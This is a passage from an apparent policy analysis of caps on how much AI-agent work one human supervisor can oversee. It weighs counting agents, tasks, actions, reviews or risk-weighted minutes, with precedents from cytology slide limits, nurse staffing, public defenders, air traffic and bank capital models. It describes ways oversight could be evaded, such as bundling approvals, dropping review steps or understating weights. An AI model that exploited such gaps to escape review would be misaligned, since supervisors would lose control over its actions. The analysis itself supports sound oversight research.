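Software already bundles requests in this way, for innocent reasons. The company Kin sells a tool for approving agents' actions. When an app sends more than 10 requests in a minute, the tool puts the rest in a single hold that the user settles with one answer, as Fortin (2026) explains in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*. So a hundred requests in a minute would need 11 answers. Fortin also mentions a developer who collects even the prompts that are blocking agents into one brief, and reads it from 8:00 to 8:30 each morning.

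Some bundling saves attention. *The Orchestration Tax is You*, a blog post on working with several agents, argues that reviewing four of them in one sitting takes much less effort than checking one, leaving, and having to recover the context on return. If each intervention takes 4 minutes and getting reoriented takes 2, as assumed earlier, four separate visits take 24 minutes. A single sitting could take as little as 18, if the jobs are similar enough that the supervisor has to get reoriented only once. A rule that banned bundling would prevent that 6-minute saving.

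A defender of the unit can reply that the rule should tie each task to something outside the software, such as an invoice, a patient or a customer's order. Sixty invoices are then sixty tasks, however the software labels them, and the supervisor can still review them in one sitting. This works well for invoices, which are already numbered, but much less well for a job like "find out why sales fell in March", which has no clear boundaries.

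Logs don't solve the problem of counting tasks, because they tend to record sessions. Sessions are easy to count in bulk. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 in a study of its coding tool, Claude Code. But a session can contain several unrelated tasks, or only part of one.

Splitting a job into more tasks is less useful for evading a cap because it raises the count, but the higher count also creates a bad incentive. A careful company that divides a job into ten small, easily checked steps would use ten places under the cap, while a careless one that hands over the whole job in a single instruction would use one.

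### Quiet tasks and long tasks

Open tasks also differ greatly in how much of the supervisor's attention they need. Suppose 40 of the department's 60 tasks are waiting for suppliers to reply and won't need anyone until tomorrow. Under a cap of 50 tasks, the department is over the limit, although its supervisor has only 20 active tasks to think about. It could comply by closing the waiting tasks and reopening them in the morning, but that would only make the record messier.

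The aircraft experiment suggests that quiet tasks still need some of the supervisor's attention. The biggest delays came from operators who hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed them, and a task that has been silent all day is easy to forget. A reasonable compromise would be to leave a task out of the count only while the software prevents the agent from acting on it. Once a supplier's reply arrives, the task would have to wait for a place under the cap before the agent could continue. This would also keep the supervisor from being overloaded if all 40 suppliers replied at once.

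Long tasks are harder to deal with, because a single one can contain hundreds of decisions. The Anthropic study gives some idea of the scale. It estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, assuming 0.75 words per token (the unit in which models produce text) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the results for several departments:

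| Department | Hours of reading per person per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

The engineers' figure works out at about 6.4 million words each, more than anyone could read in the 168 hours of a week. A cap on tasks would not limit that amount, because a longer task still counts as one. Much of the text is presumably routine, and nobody needs to read every line to supervise well. But it also contains the agent's consequential choices, and the supervisor may learn of them only if the agent stops to ask.

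The usual remedy would be to count a long task more than once, for example by counting it as two tasks after two hours without a check. Alternatively, the software could require a sign-off before each irreversible step. Either rule would discourage companies from bundling a week's work into one task. But as the rule adds checkpoints, the cap depends less on the number of tasks and more on how many reviews a person can do in an hour.

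## The case for counting actions or reviews per hour

Limiting how many checks a person does in an hour limits how rushed each one can be. If a supervisor may approve at most 20 payments an hour, there are at least three minutes for each payment on average. A cap on agents or tasks doesn't guarantee that time, because ten agents with ten open tasks might need five approvals in an hour or five hundred.

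A regulator can also calculate the cap by dividing the minutes available by the minutes a proper check takes, both of which it can measure. If a payment takes 90 seconds to check, a supervisor who does nothing else can check 40 an hour. The 70% threshold from the missile experiment would leave 42 minutes for checking, enough for 28 payments, so the invoice department's 30 would be slightly over.

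### Actions and reviews

People who propose a limit "per hour" sometimes mean the actions that agents take and sometimes the decisions that a person reviews, which are very different numbers. The agents took 2,400 actions in the invoice hour, which left 1.5 seconds to check each one. Giving every action the same 90 seconds as a payment would take 60 hours of checking for each hour of work. No cap on actions could both leave time for a real check of each one and let the department keep using agents.

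Counting actions is attractive because software already logs them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) audited 63 public papers and technical documents about agent systems. Of these, 37 clearly described how the system records what an agent does, but only 6 clearly described where it stops for a check. The audit covered only public descriptions, so some companies may have checkpoints they don't write about. Still, an inspector could usually count actions from existing records, but would probably have to ask for new ones to count reviews.

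### One hundred slides a day

The closest precedent in healthcare is a limit on reviews, specifically the number of Pap test slides a cytotechnologist may screen. Cytotechnologists are laboratory workers who examine cells from a patient's cervix under a microscope for cancer and the changes that precede it. Most slides are normal, so it is tempting to hurry. In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* exposed "Pap mills" that gave screeners an incentive to rush. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, credits that article with opening the way to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, the law behind today's limit. Before the law, some employers paid screeners by the case or demanded more than 200 slides a day.

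The federal rule, 42 CFR 493.1274, allows one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. That is 12.5 slides an hour, or 4.8 minutes each. For a shorter day the limit shrinks in proportion:

maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 / 8

Someone who screens for four hours may examine at most 50 slides. Robert Bredt, a pathologist and laboratory inspector whom Paxton interviewed, pointed out that a laboratory with only one slide a year could still break the rule by screening it in four minutes.

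The definitions close several loopholes that a cap on agents would also have to close. Each slide holds one patient's specimen, so a laboratory can't lower the count by combining patients on a slide. A screener's total includes slides examined for every employer, so taking a second job doesn't raise the limit. New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) makes explicit that breaks and other duties don't count as examining time. Each laboratory must also set a personal limit for every screener based on performance and reassess it at least every six months, and it may not use the 100-slide limit as a target.

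Bredt estimated that laboratories set 95–99% of personal limits at the maximum. They were also bad at noticing breaches. Whenever Bredt found one with a calculator during an inspection, the laboratory was surprised. The usual correction is to rescreen every slide from that day, which is a lot of work. Software that handles approvals for agents could do this arithmetic as it goes and stop offering new items at the limit.

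In *Cytology Workload Issues*, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) presentation, Gutierrez (2016) attributes the limit of 100 to expert consensus. Ann Moriarty, who chaired a national committee of cytopathologists, told Paxton that the original numbers had no scientific backing. States have set different limits. California's was 80 at the time of Paxton's article. New York's was also 80 for Pap tests, with up to 96 allowed for a screener whose accuracy justified it. In August 2026, the state proposed raising the general limit to 100.

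Moriarty nonetheless considered workload limits one of the main reasons that screening quality had risen since 1988. This opinion draws on experience, but laboratories also began rechecking old slides and tracking their rates of abnormal results during that period, so it is hard to say how much the limits contributed.

### How a slide came to count as half

The rule has long allowed some slides from other parts of the body to count as half a slide. A slide qualifies if a liquid preparation leaves the cells on no more than half of its usable area, because there is less to look at.

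In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and selects 22 fields of view for the screener to examine. The screener has to examine the whole slide only if any of those fields looks abnormal. The FDA set a maximum of 200 slides a day for this system, and later 170 for a competing system that selects ten fields.

Under both limits, a slide counted once whether the screener looked at a few fields or at everything. Faison (2012), in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, explains on the FDA's behalf why that went wrong. In the ThinPrep trial, 22% of slides needed a full examination after the selected fields, which would be 44 slides out of 200. If a full examination takes 4.8 minutes and *f* is the time for the selected fields, an eight-hour day of 480 minutes gives:

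200*f* + (44 × 4.8) = 480, so *f* ≈ 1.35 minutes

A slide that needs both steps therefore takes about 6.15 minutes. The same two times fit the rival system's limit of 170, where 31% of slides needed a full examination.

In a laboratory where half the slides need both steps, 200 slides would take (100 × 6.15) + (100 × 1.35) = 750 minutes. That is 12.5 hours of work in an eight-hour day, yet it would have been within the limit. The 200-slide limit was safe only where the share of slides needing a full examination was no higher than in the trial.

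Faison stresses that even the trial figure was an upper limit, not a normal day's work. According to Faison, the analysts left out data from screeners whose accuracy had fallen, took a rate near the top of the remaining data (the 85th to 90th percentile), and multiplied it by eight hours with no allowance for breaks.

In July 2010 the FDA told laboratories to count by how much the screener examines:

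| What the screener examines | Counts as | Time this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

A slide counts as 0.5 if it needs one step and 1.5 if it needs both, and the day's total may not exceed 100. Faison's timings would have given weights of about 0.28 and 1.28, but the rounder numbers are easier to use and stricter. If 22% of slides need both steps, a screener may now examine 138 slides a day instead of 200. If 50% do, the limit is back to 100 slides.

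Bredt reports that some screeners think the count of 1.5 is too high, because anyone who has seen the selected fields already has an impression of the slide. The trial can't settle this, because it recorded daily totals, not the time spent on each slide. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later timed 102 screeners, and Gutierrez reports that the median full examination took close to the 4.8 minutes in the rule. Gutierrez also suggested giving each screener individual weights, which the imaging machine would update from the screener's last few weeks of work. A screener who hurried would then get lower weights and a higher limit, although Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a fixed range.

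A supervisor who reads a summary of each payment and opens the full record when something looks odd works in much the same way. Suppose each summary takes 20 seconds and each full record another 4 minutes. A batch of 100 payments takes about 53 minutes if 5 need the full record, but about 113 minutes if the agents start making more mistakes and 20 need it. A flat limit of 100 payments an hour would then protect the supervisor's time least when the agents made the most mistakes. Counting summaries and full records separately avoids this problem.

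### Whether faster checking misses more

The most direct evidence that pace matters is a study by Elsheikh and colleagues, summarised in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*. When screening time fell from 5 minutes a slide to 3.7, screeners found abnormalities in 8.3% of slides, down from 10.4%. The rate of false negatives, abnormal slides that screeners passed as normal, nearly doubled from 3.8% to 7.0%.

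Evidence from a newer machine seems to point the other way. The laboratory company Hologic sells a system that photographs the whole slide and uses AI to assemble a gallery of the cells most likely to matter. Under the system's American instructions, *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), each gallery review counts as half a slide, so a screener may do 200 a day. Hologic timed 12 screeners and found almost no relationship between their speed and their accuracy. The fastest took a median of 46 seconds and caught 92.3% of the abnormal cases. The slowest took 148 seconds and caught 98.0%, but also flagged more than a quarter of the normal ones.

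This doesn't show that hurrying is harmless. Hologic compared different people, and the fast screeners may have been more skilled. Making a slow screener work at their pace could give a very different result. The screeners also fitted the study around other work, so it didn't test how they would do after 150 cases in a day. About 36% of the reviews involved abnormal cases, far more than in ordinary screening, and people probably look harder when they expect to find something that often.

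The machine does seem to help. According to the FDA's decision summary for the system, teams using the gallery passed 8.3% of abnormal cases as normal, against 9.9% when they examined glass slides by hand. For cancers alone, they had 4 misses in 96 reviews with the gallery against 1 by hand, but those numbers are too small to mean much. A fixed rate, like a cap on tasks, would therefore need revising as the tools changed. Roberson (2012) criticized the slide limit on similar grounds, since it dates from before automated screening.

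The gallery also shifted some of the work to pathologists. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025), two teams reviewed 1,500 ordinary cases with both the gallery and the older imaging system. With the gallery, the average time per case fell from 138 seconds to 70. But the screeners referred 247 cases to a pathologist instead of 153, and agreement with the original diagnosis on normal cases dropped from 96.1% to 92.0%.

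The same laboratory then adopted the system. In *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that screeners went from 74.5 to 94.7 cases a day, while each pathologist's daily reviews nearly doubled, from 24.5 to 47.3. The laboratory found slightly more abnormalities than before, but nobody checked them against biopsies. Both studies have co-authors who work for Hologic.

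A pathologist doesn't have to count slides that someone has already examined, so the extra referrals fall outside the limit. An agent cap could easily have the same loophole. First-line reviewers would stay within their hourly limit by passing anything doubtful to a manager, and nobody would count the manager's reviews.

Evidence from other kinds of image reading is weaker. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* found no statistically significant link between radiographers' workload and the accuracy of their first readings. Accuracy was always below 85% when they handled more than seven examinations an hour, but skipped readings and those marked as unsure also lowered the accuracy score. Busy radiographers may have skipped more readings without making more errors.

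Together, these results support some limit on pace, especially where the reviewer has to do the searching. They don't provide a number that would carry over to payments or software changes.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

A rate limit guarantees that a reviewer has time to look, but the reviewer may not use that time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes two reasons. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The other is approval fatigue, in which people who have to keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them.

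Slowing the requests down should help with fatigue. It probably does much less for automation bias, which can affect even the first approval of the morning. At a manageable 30 approvals an hour, a supervisor who already trusts the agent may approve a payment in five seconds and spend the rest of the two minutes on email. The record would show the same rate if the supervisor had checked each payment carefully. To find out whether the supervisor is checking, the company would need something like a seeded-error test, which places known mistakes in the queue.

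Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills it requires. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. They also cite research in which experienced programmers, instead of checking the work itself, took shortcuts such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

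This position paper builds on other people's studies, many of them about automation in general or chatbots. It makes a good case that oversight can decay, but its evidence doesn't show how many approvals an hour cause that decay. If the decay builds up over weeks, an hourly limit can't prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, deliberately preserving their skills, and using review screens that make people stop and think.

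Fatigue within a day is easier to limit. A supervisor may manage twenty approvals an hour for one hour but grow numb if the pace continues for eight, so an hourly cap also needs a daily cap, as in the rule for slides.

Fatigue is also a reason not to ask for approval of everything. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval leads to habit and superficial consent, and prefer checkpoints before consequential, hard-to-reverse actions. If the invoice software asked permission for every look-up as well as every payment, the 30 payments would be scattered among more than two thousand harmless requests. A supervisor who had just approved fifty look-ups in a row would probably approve the payment that came next.

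### A thousand changes in one action

Another problem with counting actions, unrelated to attention, is that an action can be almost any size. An agent in the invoice department might write a short script that replaces the bank details of 1,000 suppliers, then run it in a single action. Another agent might take 1,000 actions to open old invoices one at a time and look for duplicates, without changing anything.

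Under a cap of 500 actions an hour, the department could run the script but would have to stop halfway through reading the invoices. An action cap counts a file read the same as a payment, although a read can do little harm beyond exposing the file's contents and a payment may send money that can't be recovered. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, note that even a short call from one program to another may affect a live bank or hospital.

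The cap would also reward bundling. A department near its limit could combine 200 look-ups into one database query, which would be harmless and probably faster. It could as easily combine 200 payments into one file and send it to the bank. Each change would cut the count by 199. Shi and DiFranzo describe a related risk, that someone who later reads a short summary of many steps could miss the one that mattered.

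One fix is to count changes instead of commands. Databases can usually report how many records a command altered, so the script would count as 1,000 changes and the reading as none. That would catch the bank details. But a script that removed stray spaces from 1,000 phone numbers would also count as 1,000, while a single edit that raised the limit for automatic payments from $500 to $500,000 would count as one.

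### Counting only what a person reviews

A defender of rate limits can reply that the limit should count only decisions that a person reviews, because its purpose is to protect that person's time. The invoice department's count for the hour would then drop from 2,400 to 30. Agents could read any number of files without adding to the count, and the script would count when someone had to approve it.

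This is a much better unit, and the slide limit is based on it. But a supervisor can approve a run of 30 payments with one click. As with tasks, the count should be tied to something outside the software, so that each payment counts as one review, just as each slide holds one patient's specimen. For the script, the reviewer might check the code and a sample of the 1,000 changes, and the rule would have to specify how much that counts toward the cap. The FDA's half-slide is a precedent for counting a partial review as less than a full one, but it came from trials that compared the two. A company that wanted to do the same for its scripts should have similar evidence.

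The harder problem is that a company can lower the count by reviewing less. Laboratories using the imaging machines still have a person look at part of every slide, so a limit on slides per screener also limits the number of slides processed, but agents can keep working without any review. If the invoice department removed the approval step, its 30 payments would go out unchecked and its count would fall to zero, which is within any limit. A cap on reviews would encourage this, since removing a checkpoint is cheaper than hiring a second supervisor.

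A limit on reviews per hour works only alongside a rule about what a person must review. In the invoice example, requiring review of every irreversible payment would be enough. A general rule would also have to cover changes to bank details, deleted records, messages to customers and edits to the agents' own permissions. Whoever drafts it would have to judge how much harm each of these could do.

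## The case for counting workload weighted by risk

A cap on risk-weighted workload is based on sorting actions by how much harm they could do. Each item is weighted by the attention it needs, and the cap limits the weighted total.

The argument for this unit is that a supervisor's attention is the limited resource, so a cap should count attention directly instead of agents or tasks. The slide limit already does this on a small scale by counting some slides as half-slides, and the fan-out formula does something similar for robots.

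### Reviewer capacity thresholds

Reid and colleagues recommend something close to a weighted cap for organisations that run several agents together. The organisation would set a maximum sustainable review workload per reviewer for each risk tier and time period. It would also track warning signs, including how long requests have waited, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how often they override the agent. If the workload exceeds the limit, the system must slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones, or bring in more reviewers.

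The tiers also determine which actions a person reviews. Software can handle low-risk, reversible actions under a fixed policy. People still review actions that are irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar, actions that affect outsiders, and actions in which the agent has low confidence.

Separate thresholds for each tier could still overload someone. Suppose a reviewer can sustain 10 payment checks an hour at 4 minutes each, or 80 spot checks at half a minute each. Either takes 40 minutes. A reviewer who got both would have 80 minutes of work in the hour without being over the limit in either tier. The cap therefore has to add the tiers together:

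sum over risk tiers of (items per hour × share reviewed × minutes per review) ≤ usable minutes per hour

An item's weight is the share reviewed multiplied by the minutes per review. Usable minutes are the minutes left in the hour after breaks, interruptions and other duties.

### The invoice hour in minutes

Suppose the invoice department's supervisor has to check every irreversible payment against its full record, which takes 4 minutes, and spot-check 1% of the agents' other actions at half a minute each. (The 90 seconds assumed earlier would allow only a lighter check.)

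| Tier | Items in the hour | Share reviewed | Minutes per review | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible payments | 30 | 100% | 4 | 120 |
| Other actions | 2,370 | 1% | 0.5 | About 12 |
| Total | 2,400 | | | About 132 |

That is 132 minutes of work each hour, enough for 2.2 supervisors. If only 70% of each hour is usable, as the missile experiment suggested, each supervisor has 42 minutes and the department needs 3.1 supervisors. A cap of five orchestrators per supervisor would have allowed one person to supervise the same operation, because only three orchestrators were running.

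The weights also show which remedies would help. A payment is weighted at 4 minutes and any other action at 0.005, so one payment counts as much as 800 look-ups. Pausing all the low-priority agents would save only 12 minutes. Slowing the agents down would help with a brief rush, but not with a shortage that lasts all day. This department needs more reviewers, because one supervisor with 42 usable minutes an hour could do the spot checks and only about 7 payments in that time. After eight hours, roughly 180 of the day's 240 payments would still be waiting.

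A weighted cap can also deal with the script that replaced 1,000 suppliers' bank details in one action. The rule could put such scripts in a separate tier and allow 30 minutes for each.

These weights measure time rather than harm. An edit that raises the limit for automatic payments can take ten seconds to read, yet it could cost the company more than any single payment. Risk enters the formula through the share of items reviewed, which should be 100% for an edit like that, and through how thorough a check the rule requires. A regulator could try to weight items directly by potential harm, but then the total would have no natural limit like the 60 minutes in an hour, because nobody can say how many dollars of potential harm a supervisor can watch in that time.

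The result depends heavily on the minutes, though. With the 90-second check, the total falls from 132 minutes to 57, and the department needs 1.4 supervisors instead of 3.1, even though the agents have done the same work. Accurate weights therefore matter a great deal, and three other fields have tried to estimate similar ones.

### Nurses and patient acuity

Hospitals have weighted patients for decades. An acuity system scores patients by how much nursing they need, and the hospital staffs the ward according to the total score rather than the number of occupied beds. *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2020) describes several designs. With the Safer Nursing Care Tool, the most widely used in England, nurses put each patient into one of five categories, each with a multiplier for the staff it requires. Other systems break each patient's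 care plan into tasks, sometimes from a list of more than 200, and give each task a time.

California has alternated between counts and weights. Around 1980 it set a count for intensive care, one nurse for every two patients. In 1996 it required hospitals to run acuity systems and staff each shift accordingly, but gave little guidance on what made a system valid. In 1999 the legislature ordered fixed ratios for the rest of the hospital. Spetz, Seago and colleagues (2000), in *Minimum Nurse Staffing Ratios in California Acute Care Hospitals*, found "widespread distrust" of nearly all the acuity systems in use. Many nurses thought the systems were bad at predicting what the next shift would need, although the systems did somewhat better over a month or a year.

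California kept its acuity systems when the fixed ratios took effect in 2004. According to the Assembly Committee on Health's *SB 596* (2025), the ratio sets the minimum number of nurses, and the acuity system determines whether a unit needs more, based on factors such as the severity of illness and the need for special equipment.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In one comparison that Griffiths and colleagues cite, five acuity systems scored the same 256 patients. Their results correlated highly, but their average estimates ranged from 6.65 to 11.18 hours of nursing per patient per day. On a ward of 24 patients, that is a range of 160 to 268 hours a day, a gap of about 14 eight-hour shifts. Systems that agree on which patients need more care can help a ward divide its patients fairly among the nurses on duty, but they are much less useful for setting a cap, which requires an accurate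 total.

Staffing below an acuity system's target seems to be bad for patients. Griffiths and colleagues report an American study in which the risk of death rose by 2% for each shift a patient spent on a ward at least eight nursing hours below target. In an English study, the risk was 9% higher when there were fewer registered nurses than the level recommended under the Safer Nursing Care Tool. But the English study found no threshold at that level, and in Finland, wards staffed above their system's optimal level had even better results. The Finnish workload score was also not clearly better than a simple count of patients per nurse. These studies are good evidence for having more nurses but weaker evidence for the acuity weights.

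One difficulty is that the weights are averages. Griffiths and colleagues cite Belgian timings for settling a bedridden patient, in which the middle half of cases took from 5 to nearly 26 minutes. Checks on payments could easily vary as much, and a supervisor who gets several slow ones together will fall behind even if the 4-minute average is correct. Two modelling studies in the same review found that the best staffing level was above what average demand would suggest.

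Collecting enough data is also harder than it looks. *Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool* used 22,364 days of records from 81 hospital units. The recommended 20-day sample gave an estimate of how many staff to employ that was precise to about 4% on average, but most units needed far more data to get within one full-time post. Scoring every patient is also an extra job for the ward's nurses, often on every shift, according to *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data*. Software could log most of what a weighted cap on agents needs, but a person would still have to decide which tier a new kind of action belongs in.

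### Public defenders' cases

American public defenders, who represent people unable to afford a lawyer, have long had a workload limit with crude weights. In 1973 a national commission on criminal justice standards recommended that one lawyer handle no more than 150 felonies, 400 misdemeanours, 200 juvenile cases or 25 appeals a year. A lawyer with a mixed caseload could take a proportion of each. A felony therefore counted as about 2.7 misdemeanours, but a murder counted the same as a minor theft charged as a felony.

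The *National Public Defense Workload Study*, which Pace, Brink and colleagues published in 2023, replaced these limits with hours for 11 types of adult criminal case. They reviewed 17 earlier state studies and then convened 33 experienced defence lawyers. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see how the others answered, and revise their own over several rounds. Dividing a working year of 2,080 hours by the panel's figures gives a new set of annual limits:

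| Type of case | Hours per case | Cases per lawyer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 248 | 8 |
| Mid-level felony | 57 | 36 |
| Low-level felony | 35 | 59 |
| More serious misdemeanour | 22.3 | 93 |
| Less serious misdemeanour | 13.8 | 150 |

On the same 2,080 hours, the 1973 limit allowed just under 14 hours for any felony. The panel now gives about that long to the least serious misdemeanours, and 18 times as long to a murder. Even these limits allow too many cases, because 2,080 hours is 40 hours a week for all 52 weeks, with no time taken out for holidays, training or sick leave. A rule for agents would make the same mistake if it counted all 60 minutes of a supervisor's hour as usable.

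The new weights are much more detailed than the old ones, but it is hard to say how accurately they predict workload. The panel estimated how long a lawyer should spend to represent a client properly, not how long lawyers currently spend, so comparing the weights with timesheets wouldn't show whether they are accurate. A better test would be to check whether clients whose lawyers had the recommended hours were better represented, but the study didn't include one.

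Asking how long the work should take was probably still right. An overworked lawyer who spends five hours on a felony will record five hours, and a weight based on that record would make the overload look normal. Records of how long reviewers spend on agents' requests have the same problem. If tired supervisors approve payments in 20 seconds each, a cap based on their logs will count each payment as 20 seconds of work and allow each supervisor more payments.

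### Air traffic complexity

Air traffic researchers have compared weights with a plain count more directly. In the United States, the limit for a sector of airspace was a number of aircraft, called the monitor alert parameter. In *Airspace Complexity Measurement*, Kopardekar, Schwartz and colleagues (2009) examined whether a measure of complexity would do better. Ten aircraft flying in parallel at a steady height are easier to manage than ten that are climbing, turning and crossing one another's paths.

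Controllers from the Cleveland control centre handled simulated traffic in three sectors, whose limits were 14, 14 and 20 aircraft. They rated the complexity from 1 to 7 every five minutes, which produced 693 ratings over nine 75-minute runs. Kopardekar and colleagues then took 52 possible variables, such as differences in heading and the distance between aircraft, and used regression to choose 17 and give each a weight.

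The weighted model explained 69% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 46% for the aircraft count alone. In an earlier study, where controllers watched recordings instead of directing the traffic, the figures for Cleveland were 32% and 13%. The number of aircraft was still among the strongest factors in the weighted model, so the count alone was a meaningful but less complete measure.

The 69% is probably too high. Kopardekar and colleagues tested the model on the same ratings they used to build it, and a model with 17 variables will nearly always fit its own data better than a model with one. The predictions also tended to get worse as the ratings rose, perhaps because the data included few very busy periods. That is a serious weakness for a cap, which matters most when the supervisor is close to overload.

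Some weights are also hard to explain. The weights for climbing aircraft and for the number of aircraft within five nautical miles of each other are negative, although both would seem to make a controller's job harder. This can happen when variables overlap and the regression divides the effect between them. The total may still be a decent prediction, but a company whose cap tightened because of such a weight would have good reason to object.

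The ratings measured how complex the controllers found the traffic, not whether they missed anything. A similar study for agents could ask supervisors to rate their workload every few minutes and find which features of the agents' work predict the ratings. This would show what makes supervisors feel busy, but researchers would have to plant mistakes in the agents' work to learn when supervisors start to miss them.

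### Who sets the weights

Companies know their own reviews best, but they would have a reason to report low weights if a regulator let them supply the numbers. In the invoice department, understating every weight by 25% would cut the total from 132 minutes to 99. With 42 usable minutes per supervisor, the requirement would fall from 3.1 to 2.4, so the department could meet it with three supervisors instead of four.

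Moving items to a lower tier would save even more. If the department decided that 20 of its 30 payments were small enough for spot checks, the total would drop to 52 minutes and the requirement to 1.2 supervisors. An inspector would find it hard to tell whether this was a sensible decision about small payments or a way to avoid hiring anyone.

Banks have already had this kind of discretion. Regulators require them to fund part of their lending with shareholders' capital, which absorbs losses. Basel I, the first international agreement, gave each type of asset one of five fixed weights. Basel II, introduced in 2007, let large banks calculate the weights with their own risk models, so that a loan to a borrower who seemed more likely to default required more capital.

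In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied 1,603 banks in Germany. Of these, 45 adopted the new approach, moving their loans to it one portfolio at a time. A firm might therefore have loans from two of these 45 banks, one whose capital requirement for the loan depended on its own estimate of default risk and one whose requirement did not yet. Both banks were estimating the probability that the firm would default within a year, so their estimates should have been similar.

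For the same firm in the same year, banks reported 22–29% lower default risk when that figure determined how much capital they needed. At a typical level of risk, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%. Across all the loans under the new approach, using actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Bad luck doesn't explain the underestimates well, because the banks charged higher interest on loans under the new approach, which suggests they knew the loans were risky. The underestimates were also largest where a bank had most to gain from them, such as when it was short of capital. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. They found no sudden drop in the estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new approach. The gap was larger for loans made after the reform, as if the models had become less reliable once capital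 requirements depended on them. Similarly, if a company questions high estimates more closely than low ones, its weights could end up too low without anyone deciding to cheat.

Healthcare has a well-studied example of the opposite incentive. The American government pays private Medicare insurers more for sicker members, and judges sickness by the diagnoses that doctors record. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, compared these insurers with traditional Medicare, where diagnoses mostly don't affect what doctors earn. Private plans might attract different people, so the comparison used average severity scores for whole local markets. People moving between the two kinds of coverage wouldn't change a market's average, but the average rose as private plans gained members. Geruso and Layton estimated that the same person scores 6–16% higher in a private plan.

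The evidence of shading in nursing acuity systems is weaker. Spetz and colleagues reported in 2000 that nursing unions accused hospitals of designing the systems to fit their budgets, and the California Nurses Association made much the same accusation in 2025. The unions have an interest in higher staffing, and neither document measures how far off the scores are. But because nurses do the scoring, a system they don't trust is a problem even if its weights are right.

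### Outside weights, audits and fewer tiers

An independent panel could set the weights instead of the company, as the panel of defence lawyers did. But outsiders can have interests too. Defence lawyers benefit from lower caseloads, and professional reviewers might prefer generous review times. Delay is a bigger problem for agents. Fifty years passed between the commission's caseload limits and the new study, whereas a better review screen could halve the time for a payment check within months. A panel would have to repeat its work often, and for many kinds of business.

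Companies could also set the weights themselves and have someone audit them. German supervisors did this with the banks' models. To get a model approved, a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and it had to revalidate the model every year. The underestimates appeared anyway. Behn and colleagues point out that many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which made a biased one very hard for a supervisor to spot.

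Audits probably work better when the auditor has something independent to compare the weights with. The gap was smaller for the few German firms with an outside credit rating, perhaps because a supervisor could easily notice when a bank's estimate didn't match the rating. An auditor of agent supervision could create a similar benchmark by giving a sample of the company's payments to experienced reviewers with no deadline and timing their checks. If they took 4 minutes per payment and the company had reported 90 seconds, the company would have to explain the difference. Somebody would have to pay for reviewers who understood the company's business well enough to check its payments, which would be expensive.

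Using only a few tiers leaves less room for argument, and three fixed weights are much easier to inspect than thousands of parameters. Behn and colleagues think their results support simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. But Basel I had few tiers, and critics objected that a bank could move to the riskiest loans within a tier and earn more without needing extra capital. Similarly, if every payment counts as 4 minutes, a company can give its agents the largest and most complicated payments without adding supervisors.

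California's combination of a minimum and an acuity system suggests a compromise. A rule could limit each supervisor to approving 15 irreversible payments an hour, however quickly the company says it can check them, and use weights only to tighten that limit. The invoice department would then need at least two supervisors even if the company had set its weights far too low. An inspector could check the payment count without examining the weights.

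Enforcement would still take effort. The Assembly Committee on Health reports that over three years the state received 1,328 complaints and hospital reports about nurse ratios, confirmed violations in 1,099 of them, and imposed 25 fines. A fixed limit can also become the normal level of staffing. Spetz and colleagues worried that hospitals would cut staffing to the legal minimum and redesign their acuity systems to rarely require more.

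## The case for tested oversight or professional judgement instead of a fixed number

Any fixed number will be too strict for some workplaces and too lenient for others. A limit of 15 payments an hour might suit a supervisor whose agents pay new suppliers abroad, but it would waste the time of one whose agents pay the same rents every month. Weights reduce this problem, but somebody has to keep them up to date. Some people would therefore leave the number out of the law. The law could instead let a responsible professional decide how much each supervisor can handle, or require the company to prove that its supervisors catch mistakes.

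Several American states have tried leaving the number to a professional, again for pharmacy technicians.

### Washington's responsible manager

Washington State used to allow three technicians per pharmacist. It counted only actively practising pharmacists, and counted hospital pharmacists working on the wards only if the pharmacy met four further conditions. Washington State Department of Health's *Pharmacist to pharmacy technician ratio* shows all of this struck out and replaced by two sentences. The "responsible pharmacy manager" now determines the ratio, and must ensure that the pharmacists on duty can satisfactorily supervise the technicians on duty. The change took effect on 24 September 2019, according to a notice from NACDS.

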